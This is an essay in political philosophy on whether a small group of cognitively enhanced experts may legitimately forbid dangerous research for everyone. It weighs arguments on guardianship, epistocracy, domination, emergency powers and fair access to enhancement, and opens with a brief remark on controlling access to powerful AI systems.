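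A similar division for AI would give everyone access to systems that can tutor, diagnose or repair software. A few independent bodies would jointly control any system able to design a pandemic virus, with its computers located in several countries. But a general AI system can often do both kinds of work. The five-holder example would then apply mostly to the people who decide what the public version may do, and someone would need to be able to inspect them as well.

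## Whether a more intelligent few may rightly decide for everyone

Suppose a council of thirty enhanced scientists, each far more able than any ordinary researcher, forbids every laboratory in the world to work on a family of bacterial enzymes. Several hospitals had hoped to make new antibiotics from these enzymes. The council publishes its reasons in 900 pages, which no unenhanced biologist can follow past the first chapter. The poor record of unconstrained autocrats suggests that a real council might not be trustworthy. But even if this one is honest and right about the danger, it still has to show that it has the right to decide for everyone.

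### The case for guardians

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned navigation, and they dismiss the only trained navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato thought citizens should let people who understand justice and the common good govern them, just as passengers who want to arrive safely should let the navigator steer. Robert Dahl (1985) calls this idea guardianship in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy Versus Guardianship*. Confucius had held a similar view a century before Plato, and Lenin's party later claimed power because it supposedly knew the laws of history. The council has a better claim than Lenin's party, because it could show its ability by curing diseases or solving famous problems in mathematics.

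In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan favours epistocracy, rule by the knowledgeable, if it turns out to work better than democracy. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a man because they disliked his face, they would have no right to send him to prison. Brennan thinks ignorant or irrational voters wrong their fellow citizens in the same way, because governments enforce election results on people who can't opt out. He considers, for example, a council that could veto laws but not make them, whose members would have to pass a demanding test.

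The enzyme council has a similar power, since it can only forbid. This makes it less frightening than a government of philosophers, but a body that can veto any research could still stop most of medicine.

### What guardians would have to know

Dahl rejected guardianship even for nuclear weapons, which he thought offered the best case for it because few subjects are as complex and none matters more. Leaders have to decide which targets they may attack, whether to retaliate after their own cities have been destroyed, and whether surrender could ever be better than war. These are partly moral questions, and training as a physicist or general doesn't prepare people to answer them. He suspected such training might even dull their moral sense.

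The enzyme ban also raises a moral question. Suppose the council finds that the research has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people and will otherwise save ten million lives. The expected loss is eight million lives and the expected gain is nearly ten million. Someone who counts only people alive today would allow the research, while someone who also cares about future generations would probably forbid it. The council may be the only body able to calculate that risk, but that doesn't make it the best judge of how much the living owe to people who don't exist yet.

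Dahl also doubted the experts' practical judgement. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, and critics with no special knowledge correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and make arms control harder. In 1982, the command centre responsible for warning of an attack on North America still had no reliable emergency power supply. Ordinary common sense would have been enough to avoid both mistakes, though more intelligent planners might also have avoided them.

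Experts are no more consistent than other people when they choose between risks. In an experiment Dahl describes, people imagine a disease that will kill 600. One programme would save 200, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people prefer the safe programme, but when the experimenters describe the same choice in different words, most prefer the gamble. Sophisticated people switch as often as naive ones. Enhanced people might be more consistent, but consistency doesn't determine how much risk to accept.

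Shaveko replies in *The democracy and substantive justice* that governing takes virtues and skills that some people will inevitably have more of than others. If enhancement improved moral reasoning as well as scientific ability, Dahl's distinction between moral and technical knowledge would be a much weaker reason to oppose the council.

Another of Dahl's objections would remain. Citizens of a democracy can take back the power they delegate, but under guardianship they would give it up for good and could regain it only by revolution. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Kelsey made a decision for the whole country that few Americans could have made, but her superiors could have overruled her,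 and Congress could have changed the law she worked under. Nobody could overrule the council, and only its own members could tell when one of them should leave.

Democracies have not always met this standard. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes Dahl's 1953 admission that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. Van Buuren, in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, recalls President Nixon's 1974 boast that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead 25 minutes later. Congress had the power to remove him from office but could not have used it in time to prevent such an attack.

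### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) concedes more to Plato than Dahl does. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this entitles those people to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent, and the biologists have never consented to the council's authority.

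Very few people have consented to their governments either, so Estlund proposes a different test. Nobody has authority over others without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. A mistaken point of view can still be qualified, but crazy or vicious ones don't count, so a racist's objection to equal rights has no weight. Even if the pope really knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt that he did, so appealing to Catholic doctrine couldn't justify coercing them. A competent biologist who can't follow the council's 900 pages is in much the same position.

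Majority rule also puts some people under the authority of others. Estlund thinks it is easier to justify because people who lose one vote may win the next, whereas the council would permanently place one group above everyone else. Fairness is not enough, though, since tossing a coin would be just as fair. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) compares democracy to a jury trial. People must respect the verdict even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right one. For example, a jailer may not release a prisoner just because he is sure that the jury made a mistake.

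The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed in a Cato Unbound debate (2006), answering that "because I know best" is a better reason for having power than "because there are more of us". Mulligan argues that the test would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy, because reasonable people can object to each of them.

Brennan replies that an epistocrat needn't claim that experts have a right to rule. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he defends denying the vote to uninformed and irrational people as at least less unjust than letting everyone vote. On this view, their incompetence is a reason to keep power from them, whether or not anyone else deserves more of it. Hall agrees that reducing the power of the ignorant can pass Estlund's test where raising the power of experts cannot. This might justify excluding the least informed tenth of voters, but it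 doesn't help the council much, because disqualifying all but thirty of eight billion people has the same effect as putting the thirty in charge.

Estlund also doesn't fully explain which points of view are qualified. If the council had publicly and correctly predicted the results of 200 experiments that other scientists expected to fail, doubting its biology would start to look unreasonable. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the test doesn't block every argument for rule by experts, and it might not block the argument for a council with this record. A biologist could still reasonably disagree about how to weigh ten million patients against future generations.

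### Knowing whom to obey

Another objection to the council concerns whether people can identify experts, not what is reasonable. *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) starts from a case in which a plane passenger has a heart attack and a doctor on board tells a bystander how to revive him. The bystander ought to obey because the doctor's instructions make up for what the bystander doesn't know. But obeying an expert helps only if people can identify the expert more reliably than they could answer the question themselves.

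Suppose a health minister, judging for herself which research is too dangerous, is right 70% of the time. Two rival councils offer to decide for her. One is right 95% of the time, and the other, which a drug company secretly controls, is right 20% of the time. She does better by obeying a council only if she can pick the honest one more than two-thirds of the time.

People can often judge technical experts by their results. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. But Viehoff argues that people can judge a moral expert's record only by their own moral views, so in a society where those views differ, they will choose different experts. No single expert would then have authority over the whole society, even if one of them really was the best.

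People could instead follow a simple rule, such as obeying whoever sits on the council, without knowing why it works. Viehoff expects such rules to become less reliable over time, because people will seek positions of authority for the money and respect, without acquiring the ability that justified the authority. If the council chose its own successors, the public could check that they were still clever by giving them mathematical problems with known answers, but this wouldn't show whether they were still honest.

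Viehoff doesn't object to appointing experts to positions whose authority has some other basis. An elected parliament could create the council by law, choose its members for their ability and limit what they may forbid. The biologist would then have a reason to obey even though she couldn't tell whether the council was right, much as a drug company has a reason to obey a regulator it disagrees with.

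### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the original council even if all its decisions were good. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her life at will, whether or not he does. Pettit calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but she depends on him staying kind, so she has good reason to flatter him and watch his moods. The biologist would have similar reasons to please the council, because it could end her career with another decision that she couldn't understand or challenge.

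Interference isn't domination when the person affected controls it. Pettit gives the example of someone who hands a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and asks her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. She may refuse him a drink tonight, but he can end the arrangement. Similarly, an elected assembly could agree to obey the council's bans while keeping the right to lift any of them after a year's notice.

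This would make people freer, but perhaps less safe. Suppose 90 of the council's 100 bans are right and ten are mistaken, and the assembly can't tell them apart. If it lifts ten at random, it will on average restart one harmless line of research and nine dangerous ones. Outside control helps only if the assembly can tell good bans from bad ones, for example by consulting a second group of enhanced scientists who don't owe their positions to the first.

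Pettit should also worry about the laboratories' power. If a few scientists may carry out an experiment that could kill everyone, everyone else depends on their care and luck. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues similarly that no single country can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because most of the people the weapons could kill have no vote there. The fear of domination therefore counts against leaving the research uncontrolled as well as against an unaccountable council.

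### Unequal ability and equal rights

Most arguments against the council assume that the people under it keep the same rights as its members, which the philosopher Daniel Wikler has questioned. Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes his observation that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on some farms but become incompetent when they move to the city. The majority has arranged city life to suit itself, and then takes away some of these people's rights to protect them. Wikler asks whether enhanced people would be entitled to do the same to everyone else, and answers "In a word: yes." Hanson asks anyone who favours restricting other people's choices for their own good whether they would accept the same treatment from their enhanced descendants.

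A large enough enhancement could produce the situation Wikler describes. If most people gained 30 IQ points, someone with an IQ of 100 would be two standard deviations below the majority's average, as someone with an IQ of 70 is today. But many laws don't remove rights because of how a person's intelligence ranks against other people's. Under England's Mental Capacity Act of 2005, the test is whether a person can understand and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision. An ordinary person could still meet that standard for signing a lease, as long as landlords didn't start writing leases only enhanced people could read. An enhanced majority could often keep everyday decisions simple enough for ordinary people to make, instead of complicating them and then taking rights away.

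*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) accepts that competent people may sometimes restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good. But it argues on classical liberal grounds that this would not entitle an enhanced majority to do the same to people of normal ability.

Wikler's argument also fits the council badly. The council is a tiny minority, and it banned the enzyme research to protect other people from the biologists, not the biologists from themselves. A government may stop a brilliant scientist from endangering her neighbours without showing that she is incompetent, and it has no reason to take away her vote.

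A more disturbing possibility is that enhanced people would matter more than others. Many people think it is permissible to kill mice to develop a medicine for humans because they give mice a lower moral status. Enhanced people might reason the same way about everyone else. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhanced people could have a higher status. He treats personhood as a threshold, so anyone who can act on reasons and answer for their actions has full moral status, and greater ability doesn't raise it.

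Some philosophers reply that there may be higher thresholds that ordinary people can't describe, just as a mouse couldn't describe what makes someone a person. Douglas (2013) argues that Buchanan's response fails, but offers another. Even if the existence of higher-status beings made it permissible to harm ordinary people in more circumstances, the overall distribution of protection from harm might not be worse once the new beings' protection is included, though this might not reassure ordinary people.

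Even if the council had a higher moral status, it would still have to explain why other people should obey it, because status alone does not give authority. A parent has authority over a five-year-old of equal moral status, and a man doesn't gain authority over other people's horses by mattering more than they do.

### When survival is at stake

The council could reply that none of this matters in an emergency, because nobody will have any rights if everyone is dead. Estlund gives a small-scale example that supports its case. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells a passenger, Joe, to follow her instructions so that they can help the injured, and he refuses. It would be odd if he could escape his duty by being selfish, and Estlund concludes that Joe is still under her authority because he was wrong to refuse it. He should obey even when she makes a modest mistake, such as sending him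 for bandages when it would be wiser to find water first.

The biologist might have a similar duty to obey the council, but she can't see the danger and doesn't know when the ban will end. Joe can see the wreck and the injured, he knows that flight attendants train for crashes, and the flight attendant's authority will end when the rescuers arrive. Estlund says that wrongly refused consent can create a duty to obey, but doesn't by itself permit anyone to use force. The council would therefore need a further argument to justify sending the police to close the biologist's laboratory.

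The obvious argument for letting a more intelligent few decide for everyone is that nobody has a right to risk other people's lives without their consent. This is a good reason to use force if the danger is real, so most of the dispute is about who decides whether it is. Even a careful council acting in good faith would raise many false alarms. Suppose a real emergency occurs in one year out of 50, and the council recognises every one but also declares an emergency in one out of every 20 quiet years. Over a thousand years, it would declare 20 real emergencies and 49 false ones.

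The Roman republic partly solved this problem with a time limit. A consul, usually at the Senate's request, appointed a dictator for an emergency, and the dictator had to step down within six months. This worked for centuries, but the general Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. In Germany, the emergency decree that followed the Reichstag fire of February 1933 remained in force until 1945. South Africa's constitution makes it harder to continue an emergency than to start one. A declaration lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension can last at most three months. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60% of the members.

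Similar rules could let the council stop the enzyme research at once and give it a few weeks to persuade other people. But the danger from a recipe for ruin doesn't end after three months. If the council needs to keep the ban for a hundred years, it is asking for a permanent power, which an emergency can't justify.

People who reject a justified ban may still be owed something. In 1907, New York health officials confined Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid but felt well and did not believe she was infecting anyone. They released her in 1910 on condition that she stop cooking. Laundry work paid less, and she eventually took another kitchen job, at a maternity hospital where about 25 people caught typhoid. Officials confined her again until she died in 1938, although by then they knew of several hundred other healthy carriers and had left nearly all of them free.

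The officials were right about the danger, and Mallon was wrong to go back to cooking, but she might not have done so if they had replaced her lost wages. The biologist could fairly ask for another job at the same salary, a hearing before people the council didn't appoint, and the freedom to say publicly that the council is wrong. The patients who had been waiting for the new antibiotics may have an even stronger claim to help, since they took no risks with anyone's life.

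### Who may become enhanced

Other people can't follow the council's reasons partly because only its members have had the enhancement. If others could have it too, some of them could read the 900-page argument and tell everyone else whether it was sound. Fair access therefore affects whether the council can be held accountable, as well as who gets the best jobs.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen gives moral and political reasons for making enhancement generally available. He sees a strong moral case for sharing an effective method, though he doesn't think whoever discovers it must share it immediately. Even if keeping it from others could be moral, he argues that a member of society in good standing shouldn't do so, because it would cause a great deal of justified conflict. He thinks the case for sharing is stronger for methods that affect future children. Parents already use embryo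 screening to lower the risk of disease, and society has a strong interest in giving everyone equal access once the expensive early stages of development are over.

During those early stages, somebody would have to ration the treatment. If clinics sold it to the highest bidders, the people able to check the council would all be rich, and many might share the council members' interests. A lottery would do better. In a country of 50 million, a lottery that treated one person in 10,000 would produce 5,000 enhanced people from every region, trade and political party. They would have no shared loyalty to the council, and a biologist could ask one of them she trusted whether the ban made sense.

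General access would also increase the danger the council was trying to prevent. Suppose one person in a million would use greater intelligence for mass murder. The 5,000 lottery winners would have about a 0.5% chance of including such a person, but if all 50 million people had the treatment, about 50 of them would probably be potential mass murderers. A government that took both fairness and safety seriously might start with a lottery and widen access as its defences improved. Those who had to wait could reasonably object unless the government published the conditions for widening access in advance.

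Some people would refuse the treatment even if it were free, perhaps because they thought it risky or feared becoming somebody else. They couldn't fairly complain that the council had shut them out. But altering one's brain is a lot to require for a say in how one is governed, so they should keep their votes. If the only effective methods worked on embryos, no living adult could join the council, however fair the scheme was. Their children might, but for at least the first twenty years, everyone living under the council's decisions would have to take somebody else's word that those decisions were right.
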